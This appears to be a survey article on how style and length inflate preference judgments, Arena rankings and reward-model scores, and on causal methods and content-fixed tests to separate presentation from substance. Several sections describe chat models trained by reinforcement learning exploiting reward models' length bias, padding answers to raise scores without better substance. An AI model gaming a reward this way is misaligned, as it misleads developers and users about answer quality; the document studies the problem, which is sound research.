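# Separating style from substance in preference judgments and reward models

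## How presentation gets into preference scores

A preference judgment is a person's or model's choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Organisations that build or rank chatbots collect these judgments in large numbers because choosing between two answers is easier than grading one and works even for questions with no answer key. They use the results to rank models and train new ones. A judge reacts to an answer's substance and style together. Substance is what the answer says and whether it is correct, complete and relevant. Style, or presentation, covers length, markdown (the markup behind headings, bold type and bullet lists), emoji, tone and how confident the wording sounds. The vote records only which answer won, so it doesn't show whether substance or style decided the choice.

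### A short right answer and a long wrong one

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes a test set of answers to the same prompts in different styles. One of the prompts is "What happened to Schrödinger's cat?" The short answer is a single correct sentence saying that the cat belongs to a thought experiment about quantum superposition and counts as both alive and dead until someone observes it. The long answer has a heading, bold type, the physicist's full name and a description of the box with its radioactive atom. Its one error is on the most important point, because it attributes the paradox to quantum entanglement, a link between particles, instead of superposition.

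A reward model learns from preference judgments to give any answer a numerical score. Liu and colleagues tested one, URM-LLaMa-3-8B, on plain-text versions of the cat answers. It gave 4.48 to a correct sentence, 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" swapped in, and 4.66 to the wrong sentence with an extra clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics. The error lowered the score by 0.01, and the extra clause raised it by 0.19. Other reward models also did poorly. On the part of the test where the wrong answer has the richer style, thirteen of the twenty models with the best overall scores picked the right answer less than half the time.

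An LLM judge is a language model prompted to compare or grade answers. Strong current judges would probably choose a correct answer over a better-presented wrong one. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave several judges pairs in which the wrong answer had the advantage in style. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer over a longer wrong one 94.0% of the time, and over a wrong one with typeset equations and step headers 97.6% of the time. The smaller Gemma 4 26B did so 76.4% and 91.2% of the time. Both tests used school maths problems, though, which the judge can solve for itself.

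Errors are more common on more general prompts and with somewhat older judges. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) took pairs with a human label, had a model shorten the better answer and lengthen the worse one, and counted how many previously correct judgments flipped. The length changes flipped 11.2% of correct judgments for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The same test with attractive formatting flipped 22.1% and 41.1%, respectively. For seven reward models, the length changes flipped between 12.5% and 38.2% of correct judgments.

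Human voters may struggle most with pairs like the cat example, since someone who asks the question often can't tell superposition from entanglement. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed a dataset in which 1,396 people first said what they wanted from an AI system and then rated 29,347 answers. Helpfulness and factual accuracy ranked highest among the stated wishes. Yet features the survey never mentioned, including length, tracked the ratings at least as closely as text measures of the qualities people had named. Text measures of accuracy are crude, so this result probably understates how much people cared about accuracy, but it does indicate that they rewarded length.

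### From votes to rating points

Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks chat models by votes. A visitor types any prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad" (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, *Chatbot Arena*, 2024). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. By January 2024 it had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 people.

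To turn votes into a ranking, the site fits a Bradley-Terry model, a logistic regression that gives each chat model a single strength score. If models A and B have strengths a and b, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The difference a − b is the log-odds that A wins, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing. Only differences in strength affect these odds, so the fit sets one model's strength to zero and chooses the others to make the observed votes most probable. The Arena used Elo scores, the rating method from chess, before it changed to Bradley-Terry, which gives better statistical estimates.

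Leaderboards often still print the result on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Since e^(a − b) = 10^(points/400), one unit of log-odds is 400 / ln 10, or about 174 points. A 174-point lead corresponds to winning 73% of the time, and a 100-point lead to 64%.

The formula has one number per model, so anything that wins votes raises that number, including length. *Search Arena* (2025), an analysis of votes on chatbots that search the web, included a length term in its regression and found that the log-odds of winning rose by 0.334 for each unit of the length measure. If two models write answers of equal substance but one model's are a unit longer, the longer answers would win 58% of the time, and a plain Bradley-Terry fit would count this as about 58 points of strength. For factual lookups the coefficient was 0.156, worth about 27 points, so the size of the effect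 depends on what people ask.

### From votes to a chat model

A reward model uses the same formula with a different meaning for the letters. In place of a fixed strength for each chat model, a neural network reads the prompt x and an answer y and computes a score R(x, y). The probability that a judge prefers answer 1 to answer 2 is then

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^(R(x, y₂) − R(x, y₁)))

Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log P over the choices that the judges actually made.

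Rewarding length is an easy way to lower that average. If the longer answer wins 60% of the pairs, a network whose only input was which answer was longer would do best by giving the longer one a bonus of ln(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. The network can learn from a length difference in nearly every pair, whereas knowing what entanglement is helps with very few.

The policy is the chat model in training. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score higher. The objective subtracts β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the starting model, which measures how much their probability distributions differ. This penalty is meant to keep the policy from drifting into nonsense that scores well.

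This objective has a known solution, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) uses in its analysis. The optimal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its probability under the starting model times e^(R/β). A length bonus of 0.41 multiplies the odds of writing the longer of two answers by e^(0.41/β). If β were 1, the factor would be 1.5, matching the judges' three-to-two preference. In practice, β is much smaller. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) uses 0.04, which makes the factor 1.5 to the power of 25, or about 25,000. Real training stops well short of the optimum, and a real reward model doesn't add a flat bonus for length. Still, the arithmetic shows how judges' mild preference for longer answers can produce a chat model that rarely writes a short one.

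Best-of-n sampling applies the same pressure without further training. A developer draws n answers from the policy and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. If the reward model tends to score longer answers higher, the selected answers will also tend to be longer.

### Singhal and colleagues on length

Researchers had noticed before 2023 that answers grow longer in this kind of training, and had mostly dismissed it as an artefact of the algorithm. Singhal and colleagues tried to measure how much of the improvement came from length. They took 7-billion-parameter Llama models already fine-tuned on example answers, trained a reward model on each of three public preference datasets, and optimised a policy against each reward model with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The datasets were WebGPT, which contains long answers to open questions;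 Stack, which contains technical questions from StackExchange; and RLCD, which contains conversations in which a model was told to be helpful or unhelpful.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | human annotators | upvotes | the instructions given to the model |
| Pairs in which the longer answer is the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation of reward with length, among eight answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
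| Average answer length before and after PPO, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain that length does not explain | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length as the only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT is the only one of the three datasets whose labels come from paid annotators comparing answers. They chose the longer answer just 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model trained on their choices had the strongest correlation with length.

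To separate the reward gained through length from the rest, the researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or a piece of one) and compared average rewards before and after PPO inside each bin. A policy that had learned to write better answers of the same length would score higher within the bins, while one that had only learned to write more would move into higher bins without gaining inside them. On WebGPT, almost all of the gain came from longer answers. Length seems to account for less of the gain on Stack, but answers there were already close to the maximum length when training began, which left little room to gain reward by lengthening them.

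The second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on how close an answer's length was to a target somewhat above the starting average. PPO with this length-only reward did about as well as PPO with the learned reward on all three datasets. The scorer was a simulated panel of twelve LLM annotators, which may also favour length. To try to control for that, the experiment also scored the longest of eight answers sampled from the starting model. On WebGPT those answers averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of comparisons, while the policy trained with the length-only reward averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so its wins did not come only from the annotators favouring longer answers. The paper suggests that the penalty for leaving the starting model may have pushed the policy to fill the extra space with description instead of repetition. By this measure, the reward model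 had learned nothing useful beyond length, which the win rate alone would not have revealed.

They also looked at which training pairs the reward models learned easily. On most pairs, the score difference stayed near zero from one pass through the data to the next. Where the difference was large, the model mostly scored the longer answer higher, even when it was confidently wrong. To test whether an imbalance in the labels was the cause, they retrained on data in which longer and shorter answers won equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation with length disappeared and accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, nearly chance, which suggests that the first model relied mostly on length. On RLCD, the correlation only fell from 0.67 to 0.62, so label imbalance can't fully explain it there.

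### What later work found

Some of the problem persists beyond these small models and their 2023 data. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, trained a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B on an unmodified, widely used preference dataset. On RM-Bench, it chose the right answer 87.6% of the time when style favoured that answer and 42.4% when style favoured the wrong one. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, tested five reward models on real Arena votes that went against the usual style cues. The models agreed with the voters on 20% to 51% of the pairs.

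The direction of the length bias has changed in some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school maths problems, each with a concise correct answer, a wordy correct answer and a wrong answer. The wordy answers averaged 477 words and the other two kinds under 190. An older model, built on DeBERTa, was at chance when the correct answer was concise and did much better when it was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data against wordiness, penalised the wordy correct answer, so a short wrong answer could beat it. Length affected the score in all five models. The direction may also vary with the task. When Zhou and colleagues ran two of the same newer models on general prompts, a long wrong answer still flipped 12.5% and 15.5% of their correct judgments.

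### Leaderboards, training and users

Part of the gap between two models on a leaderboard may come from differences in how they write. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of the French government-backed arena Compar:IA, points out that arena rankings measure preference and do not directly measure accuracy or capability. Longer answers in that arena also tend to contain more lists and bold text, so an apparent preference for length may be a preference for formatting.

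A bias toward presentation compounds during training because the chat model's answers become the ones compared in the next round. If a team evaluates its new model with the same kind of judge used to train it, the scores will improve whether or not the substance did, as happened with the length-only reward.

Preference scores influence the answers users get, so in medicine a mismatch between preference and quality could do harm. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of AI answers to clinical cases, the winning answers were systematically longer than the losing ones, without a corresponding gain in safety. LLM judges also tend to favor longer answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.31 places better when the judges compared answers to the same question, and up to 3.00 places better in multi-turn conversations.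 The comparison holds the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer constant, but not the content, and a medical answer twice as long may well contain more medical information.

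## Style as confounder, mediator or part of the answer

Adjusting a preference score for style requires first deciding what the adjusted score should measure. Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes and also writes longer answers. The 60% correctly measures how often people prefer A's answers as written. A developer might instead want to know how often people would prefer A if both models wrote at the same length, or if A dropped only the words its readers didn't need. Estimates of these three quantities from the same votes can differ.

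Style control adds measured style differences to the Bradley-Terry regression to estimate model scores with style held equal. It is therefore meant to answer the equal-length question. Arena's leaderboard has shown the style-controlled ranking by default since May 2025 (*RSI Arena*, 2026), so many people now read its results.

### The causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each cause to each of its effects. The graph for a preference vote should include the prompt, the identity of the model that answers, the answer's substance and style, and the vote. The prompt and the model each have arrows to both substance and style. They affect substance because some questions are harder than others and some models know more. They affect style because a request for a recipe invites a list and some models write at length regardless of the prompt. Substance and style each have an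 arrow to the vote.

Substance also affects style, because an answer with more content needs more words. This effect causes most of the problems with controlling for style.

No arrow runs from style to model identity, since the model exists before it writes anything. When the site draws the two models at random, no arrow runs from the prompt to model identity either. But users sometimes pick the models themselves, and a user with a hard coding question may pick different models from a user who wants a poem. Of the decisive votes from the French arena Compar:IA in *What Wins a Vote?*, 72% come from random pairs and 19% from pairs that the user picked.

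### Two readings of length

A confounder is a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. If doctors give a drug mostly to younger patients, who are more likely to recover anyway, a comparison that ignores age overstates the drug's benefit. Adjusting for age corrects this error. A mediator is a factor through which a cause produces part of its effect. If the drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure, comparing patients with equal blood pressure leaves out part of the drug's real effect.

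Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang introduced the Arena's version of style control in an August 2024 blog post, *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, which treats length as a confounder. They argue that including length in the regression can separate its effect on votes from the model's own coefficient, which will then better reflect the model's "intrinsic ability". They add that the definition of a confounder is partly a matter of interpretation.

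On the graph, length can't confound the effect of model identity on the vote, because the model influences length and length doesn't influence which model answered. In the Compar:IA votes, one standard deviation more bold text goes with 29.1% higher odds of winning when the regression leaves out model identity, and 11.0% higher odds when it includes it. A good part of the raw pattern therefore comes from stable differences between models.

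Style fits the word "confounder" better when the question is about substance instead of models. Model identity and the prompt affect both substance and style, so an estimate of how strongly votes respond to substance has to allow for style. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a simple case in which a hidden variable raises both content quality and answer length, but preference depends on content alone. An ordinary reward model still gives length a positive weight, which a writer can exploit by padding. Removing the part of quality and preference that length predicts brings the weight to about zero. Because the simulation assumes that length has no true effect on preference, it can't show whether real votes work this way. The training method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) also assumes that the true reward depends only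 on attributes such as factuality and relevance, and it treats length and formatting as spurious.

In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe length as an "undesirable mediator". AlpacaEval is an automatic benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The length-controlled version estimates what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's.

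They call it undesirable because of incentives. The benchmark's designers originally did not correct for length because human annotators showed a similar preference for longer answers. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, chat models could gain from the automatic judge's preference in ways that would probably not have worked on people. A feature that at first predicts human choices can stop predicting them once developers optimise for it.

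Neither camp uses its own term consistently. Dubois and colleagues also call length a confounder in places. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which uses the Arena's method, refers to "potential confounding effects" and then says that style control shows what the preference would be if everyone had the same style, which is a question about a mediator. The regressions are also similar, so the choice of word hardly changes the result, but it does change what a reader can conclude from it. If length is a confounder, the adjusted ranking corrects a mistaken raw one, whereas if length is a mediator, both rankings can be right because they measure different things. The graph supports the mediator reading for any ranking of models.

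### Total effect and controlled direct effect

The total effect of model identity on the vote covers every difference between the models' answers, in content, length and appearance. When models are paired at random, the ordinary Bradley-Terry score estimates this effect. It is the right effect to estimate for someone who regards style as part of the answer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, in human preference, how an answer says something counts along with what it says.

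The controlled direct effect is the effect that remains when the mediator has the same value for both sides. *Bayesian data fusion for unmeasured confounding* (2019) gives the standard formula:

CDE = E[Y(a, m) − Y(a\*, m)]

Here Y is the outcome, a and a\* are two values of the cause, and m is the chosen value of the mediator. For a leaderboard, the cause is which model wrote the answer, Y is the vote, and m is a length difference of zero. Style control estimates this quantity on the log-odds scale. *RSI Arena* describes its ratings in the same way, with a rating gap predicting how often the stronger model should win when the two answers do not differ in style.

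Such an estimate requires that each model write some answers at comparable lengths. It also requires that no unmeasured factor influence both the cause and the outcome, and that none influence both the mediator and the outcome. Random pairing satisfies the first of these two conditions. The extra arrow from substance to style violates the second, because substance affects both length and the vote, and the regression has no measure of it.

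Substance is a treatment-induced confounder here, which *Proximal Mediation Analysis with Unmeasured Treatment-Induced Confounding* (2026) defines as an intermediate variable that the treatment affects and that then confounds the relation between mediator and outcome. The treatment is the choice of model, and the mediator is length. Changing the model changes the substance, which then distorts the estimated effect of length.

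A model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, partly because it sometimes has more to say. If people vote for the fuller answers, the regression's length coefficient rises and includes some of the value of the additional content. Setting the length difference to zero then removes that value from the scores of models that write more.

The natural direct effect would be harder to estimate than the controlled direct effect. As *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010) explains, it uses the value that the mediator would naturally take under one of the conditions, instead of a single chosen value. Taken literally, a question about answers "as long as the baseline's" is close to this. *BayesGmed* (2022) lists four assumptions for natural effects, and the controlled direct effect needs only the first two. The fourth rules out any confounder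 of mediator and outcome that the cause influences, even a measured one. Substance is such a confounder, so the controlled direct effect is the more realistic target. Good measurements of substance would help to estimate it, but the fourth assumption would still fail for the natural effect.

### When length makes the answer better

Li and colleagues give the clearest argument against their own adjustment. A step-by-step explanation can make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better, and their regression doesn't account for this.

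Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, measured how large this effect can be. They gave several models the same maths problems under 31 different instructions about how to write out the reasoning. These are GPT-4o's results on one set of 500 problems:

| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Give only the final answer | 10 | 42% |
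| Do not use proper grammar | 189 | 79% |
| Be concise | 415 | 80% |
| Think step by step | 586 | 81% |

Going from 10 to 189 tokens nearly doubles the accuracy, and the next 397 tokens add two percentage points. The Arena measures the length difference between two answers as (A − B)/(A + B), where A and B are their lengths. This gives 0.90 for the first step and 0.51 for the second, from 189 to 586 tokens. A single length coefficient would therefore penalize the second step more than half as much as the first. No one value of the coefficient is right for both steps, because the second produced only about a twentieth of the gain in accuracy.

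Lee and colleagues explain the pattern with a threshold. On most problems, a given model fails below a minimum number of tokens and succeeds above it, almost regardless of the wording. For one problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the threshold was about 53 tokens. A rule based only on such thresholds correctly predicted about nine in ten successes and failures. Up to the threshold, length is part of the substance, because the model needs to write the steps to get the answer right.

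This part of the objection has probably weakened since 2024, because many current models reason in hidden text before they reply, and the voter sees only the reply. *What Wins a Vote?* removes hidden reasoning wherever it is marked in the data. A model that has already worked out the solution can state it correctly in one line. But the reader may be unable to follow or check that line, so explanation in the visible answer may still help.

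### Prompt difficulty

The prompt also affects both length and quality, which can make longer answers look worse. Su, Healey and colleagues (2025), in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*, sampled ten answers to each maths question from two small reasoning models. On the harder question set, wrong answers averaged over 6,000 tokens and correct ones under 3,000. Much of this gap arises because hard questions produce both long answers and errors. Among the ten answers to the same question, accuracy typically rose a little with length and then fell, peaking somewhere between the shortest and fourth-shortest answers.

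Other work on reasoning length supports this. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports that harder questions need up to 2.9 times as much reasoning, but that the correct attempts at any one question are typically the shorter ones. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) finds the rise and fall mainly on questions that a model gets right only some of the time.

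These results seem to conflict with those of Lee and colleagues, where longer reasoning gave better answers, but the two studies differ in what determined the length. Lee and colleagues varied it by instruction, and the instructions that produced the shortest reasoning cut out steps the model needed. Su and colleagues let the model write freely, and an unusually long attempt is then often a sign that its reasoning has gone wrong.

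Both answers in an arena vote reply to the same prompt, so the prompt's difficulty can't by itself favour one side, but it can change what a length difference means. When extra length brings needed steps, the longer answer wins partly on merit, and the style coefficient overstates voters' taste for length. When extra length is a sign of confusion, voters who notice the errors choose the shorter answer, and the coefficient understates that taste. A regression with one length coefficient averages over both kinds of prompt. Dubois and colleagues include a term for the difficulty of each instruction, which makes their estimates more precise but doesn't let the effect of length vary with difficulty.

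### What preference data can't settle

More votes would not solve this problem. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many different reward functions fit the same preference data equally well, whatever the sample size. A feature people care about and one that only accompanies it can produce the same votes. They call a feature spurious if it has no direct causal effect on the true reward. Identifying such features from observed data requires strong assumptions, including that no unobserved factor influences both the features and the reward. They place length somewhere between spurious and causal. It affects the reward directly, because a longer answer can be more comprehensive, and indirectly through features such as hedging, the wording that expresses uncertainty.

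*What Wins a Vote?* runs into the same limit with real votes. Models that use more bold text, lists and headers tend to have higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60. Voters may be rewarding the formatting, but stronger models may also organise their answers better. The paper concludes that its data can't show how much of the correlation each explanation accounts for. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and Li, 2025), in which the Arena team extended its method to sentiment, also warns that a positive tone may go along with better answers.

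### One length difference, several win rates

If one model answers in 600 tokens and the other in 200, the normalised length difference is (600 − 200)/(600 + 200) = 0.5. With a fitted style coefficient of 0.8 per unit, the longer answer has a log-odds advantage of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. If the models don't otherwise differ in the regression, the longer answer would win 1/(1 + e^(−0.4)), or about 60%, of the votes.

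Full style control sets the length difference to zero, and the predicted win rate becomes 50%. But suppose that half of the advantage came from explanation that readers needed and half from padding. Then 0.2 of the log-odds comes from substance, and the win rate due to substance alone is 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)), or 55%.

| What the score should credit | Log-odds kept | Win rate | Gap in rating points |
|---|---|---|---|
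| The whole advantage of the longer answer | 0.4 | 60% | 69 |
| The half that comes from needed explanation | 0.2 | 55% | 35 |
| None of it | 0 | 50% | 0 |

The votes are identical in every row. The model's win rate on substance alone can also be below the 50% that the regression reports. If voters' taste for length added 0.5 to the longer answer's log-odds of winning and errors in the additional text subtracted 0.1, the longer answer would still win 60% of the time and the regression would still report 50%. On substance alone, the model would win about 47.5% of the time.

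To choose between these figures, someone has to vary the style and keep the content fixed. The direct way is to use a content-fixed pair, two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, only in style. An experimenter could pad the 200-token answer to 600 tokens without adding information, then have people vote between the two versions. If the padded version wins 60%, presentation accounts for the whole advantage. If it wins 55%, presentation accounts for half, and if the vote is even, the longer original answer owed its advantage to substance. About 1,600 votes would give a margin of error of 2.5 points, enough to tell these outcomes apart. Li and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they planned randomised trials of length and markdown, and in September 2026 *What Wins a Vote?* still called for arenas to run such experiments.

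Fresh and Shin (2026) show in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* that random assignment to a condition in a chatbot experiment identifies the effect of the assignment, not the effect of a particular feature of the resulting text. For example, if a model is randomly told to be brief in some conversations and detailed in others, a difference in outcomes may not be due to length alone, because an instruction to be brief can also remove content.

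In a test of this kind, Dubois and colleagues told a GPT-4 model to be as concise as possible while keeping all the necessary information. Its win rate against its own standard answers was 22.9%, or 41.9% after length control. The corrected rate would have been 50% if the shorter answers were as good as the standard ones and the correction were exact. Either the short answers left out something of value or the regression under-corrected, and the test doesn't show which.

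Another remedy for an unmeasured factor that affects both mediator and outcome is to combine random allocation of the cause with an instrumental variable, which shifts the mediator and affects the outcome only through it. Orihara, Imori and colleagues (2024) take this approach in *Robust Estimation and Model Selection for the Controlled Directed Effect*. A site could come close to an instrument for formatting by randomly displaying the same markdown as formatted or as plain text. Length has no obvious instrument, since nearly anything that makes an answer longer also changes what it says.

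Independent grades offer an easier check. On questions with known solutions, a researcher can add correctness to the regression and see how far the length coefficient falls. In the example, a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 would point to 55%. Correctness doesn't cover completeness or clarity, though, and if an LLM judge grades those, its own preference for length may bias the grades.

These experiments can separate needed explanation from presentation, but the developer still has to decide whether the presentation people chose is part of a good answer. If the padded version won 60% of the votes, its score should be 60% when the developer counts that presentation and 50% otherwise.

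## Testing whether presentation alone changes a judgment

Pairs of texts with the same content but different styles can test a crowd of annotators, an LLM judge or a reward model. The main difficulty is making the pairs, because nearly every way of changing a text's style also changes something else about it.

### Running the test

The tester collects prompts like those the judge will handle in practice, takes one answer to each, and makes a second version with more or less of one feature, such as bold type. Someone checks that both versions make the same claims. The judge then sees the prompt and the two unlabeled versions, and picks one or calls a tie.

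The order of the answers can change a judgment. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) found that GPT-4 and Claude-1 leaned towards whichever answer came first, while expert annotators leaned towards the second. If a judge picks the first answer 60% of the time regardless of formatting, and the bold version always comes first, the judge will seem to prefer bold type. Showing every pair in both orders gives the bold version win rates of 60% and 40%, which average to 50%. Human judges might recognise a pair the second time, so the tester can randomise the order for them instead.

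The result is the win rate of the changed version, counting a tie as half a win. A rate of 50% means the feature had no effect on average. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Three votes on the same pair aren't three independent observations, because they share the same prompt and flaws in the rewrite.

A reward model gives scores instead of votes, so the tester averages the score difference R(x, y₁) − R(x, y₀) between the two versions. The formula used in training converts this difference into a predicted preference. For example, the extra clause raised the score of the Schrödinger's cat answer by 0.19, which corresponds to a 55% preference for the version with the clause. Reward models score on different scales, so to compare them, the tester divides each difference by the spread of that model's scores.

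When two versions of an answer differ only in style, showing them side by side can exaggerate the effect of style because the judge has little else to choose by. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, suggest this as one reason people reacted differently to some features in content-fixed pairs than in ordinary preference data. A tester can avoid the problem by comparing each version with the same third answer. If the plain version beats the third answer 50% of the time and the bold version beats it 55% of the time, bold type raises the win rate against a realistic opponent by five percentage points.

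Another way is to show each person only one version. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) randomly assigned 4,927 people to see search answers with or without cues such as references and highlighting of uncertain passages. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) used texts written in advance and randomised the speed and order in which the words appeared on the screen, so the text itself stayed the same.

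### Why rewriting changes more than the target feature

Formatting is the easiest feature to isolate. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026, *SteerRM*) had a language model write 500 answers in markdown and then produce a plain version of each by deleting only the markup. A program checked that no formatting marks remained, and the researchers read 50 random pairs to confirm that the information was the same. The reader still loses something when the markup is deleted, because a heading tells them what a passage is about before they read it.

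Length is much harder to change on its own. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) describes an attempt to match the length of a set of restyled answers by truncating the original answers at a sentence boundary. This kept the opening, which states the main position, and removed the questions to the user, hedges and lists that came later. The shortened answers therefore also sounded more certain.

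Most testers ask a language model to do the rewriting. For example, *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a study of warm and neutral chatbots, used a chatbot to rewrite neutral answers in a warm tone instead of generating warm answers separately, which could have introduced different facts. It did this for a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, so that tone and correctness varied independently.

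But a model told to change one thing often changes others. It may correct spelling, tidy the layout or add an explanation. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, a model was prompted to make an answer longer and change nothing else. The original answer was that regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The rewrite added references to jogging and cycling, a minimum of 30 minutes a day, resistance training and the stress hormone cortisol. Anyone who chose the longer version might have done so for the advice rather than the length.

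### Comparing two rewrites

As a remedy, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) proposed in *RATE* comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, instead of with the original answer. Both texts have then been through the language model, so both contain the changes it tends to introduce.

They demonstrated this with film reviews, testing whether starting with a vowel changes a reward model's score, which it should not. They put spelling errors into the reviews that started with a vowel and left the others alone. One of the misspelled reviews scored −7.6. GPT-4o was told to make it start with a consonant and change nothing else, but it also corrected the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. The difference suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. GPT-4o then rewrote the corrected review to start with a vowel again. This version kept the correct spelling and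 also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

If Re(y, 1) is answer y rewritten to have the feature and Re(y, 0) is y rewritten to lack it, the estimated effect for an answer that already has the feature is

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

For an answer that lacks the feature, it is

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

The method averages these differences over all the answers. It can also average the two groups separately, since the effects may differ. For example, adding 100 words to a very short answer may help it more than removing 100 words from a long one hurts it.

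As Reber and colleagues put errors into more of the words, both the single-rewrite method and a plain comparison of average scores showed a growing penalty for starting with a vowel, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero. They also used a sentiment classifier as a stand-in for a reward model, since a review's length should hardly affect whether the classifier labels it positive. As they sampled the reviews to make length more strongly correlated with positive sentiment, the plain comparison showed a large effect of length, the single-rewrite estimate drifted towards a negative effect, and the double-rewrite estimate held steady. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost them about $60.

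The method's mathematical guarantee requires that a rewrite's side effects follow the same pattern in both directions and shift the score by an amount that doesn't depend on the feature under test. Spelling correction meets the first condition, because GPT-4o corrects errors whichever way it is rewriting. Length often doesn't, because lengthening an answer adds facts and shortening it removes them, so the two rewrites still differ in content. The double rewrite corrects only for habits such as tidier grammar, so for length, someone has to check the claims in both versions.

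On several leading reward models of 2024, the double-rewrite method found much smaller effects of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. That conclusion is hard to extend to every reward model, since Singhal and colleagues raised reward mostly by lengthening answers. But their policies could add descriptive content as they added words, and a reward model might have rewarded some of that content. Given the 2024 result, a correlation between reward and length is weak evidence by itself of how padding would change a model's reward.

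### People

Wu and Aji tested human and model judges on answers that contained deliberate flaws. They took 40 questions that need no special expertise and had GPT-4 write twelve kinds of answer to each, varying the length, the factual errors and the quality of the English. They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions. Pairing every kind with every other, in both orders, gave 5,280 comparisons. The judges were 377 crowd workers, 20 experts with at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country, GPT-4 and Claude-1. The experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons.

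Each kind of answer received an Elo rating as if it were a chat model, starting from 1,000. These are five of the twelve:

| Kind of answer | Crowd workers | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 | 1482 | 1320 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 | 1096 | 1052 |
| About three minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 | 1206 | 1182 |
| About three major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 | 861 | 979 |
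| Correct but ungrammatical, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 | 771 | 904 |

Crowd workers rated long answers with major errors 55 points above short correct ones, equivalent to the long answer winning about 58% of the time. The errors were obvious. For example, one answer about stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute playing and yoga. Experts rated the short correct answers 137 points above the long ones with major errors, but with as few as 28 expert comparisons for each kind of answer, an expert rating could be off by 100 points.

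GPT-4 and Claude-1 penalized major errors more than the crowd did, but they rated correct answers with bad grammar below answers with major errors. Both also preferred a long answer with minor errors to a short correct one. GPT-4 sometimes mentioned the errors in its explanation and still chose the longer answer.

These pairs do not hold content fixed, because GPT-4 wrote each kind of answer separately and a 50-word answer usually contains less advice than a 100-word one. The ratings show how judges weigh length and language against accuracy, but not how much of the preference for length came from the additional advice.

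Asking about accuracy separately helped GPT-4, which rated short correct answers at 1158 and long answers with minor errors at 993, reversing the order of its overall ratings. It did not help the crowd workers, who gave nearly the same accuracy ratings to short correct answers (963) and short answers with major errors (955). This suggests that they were not checking the facts, which no change to the question could fix.

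Length also affects whether people notice an error. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants answered questions after reading a short, medium or long response from a model. When the response was wrong, their estimated chance of answering correctly was 25% with a short response, 54% with a medium one and 31% with a long one. When the response was correct, the chance was between 71% and 81% at every length. A medium-length response may give enough reasoning to reveal a mistake without so much text that readers miss it.

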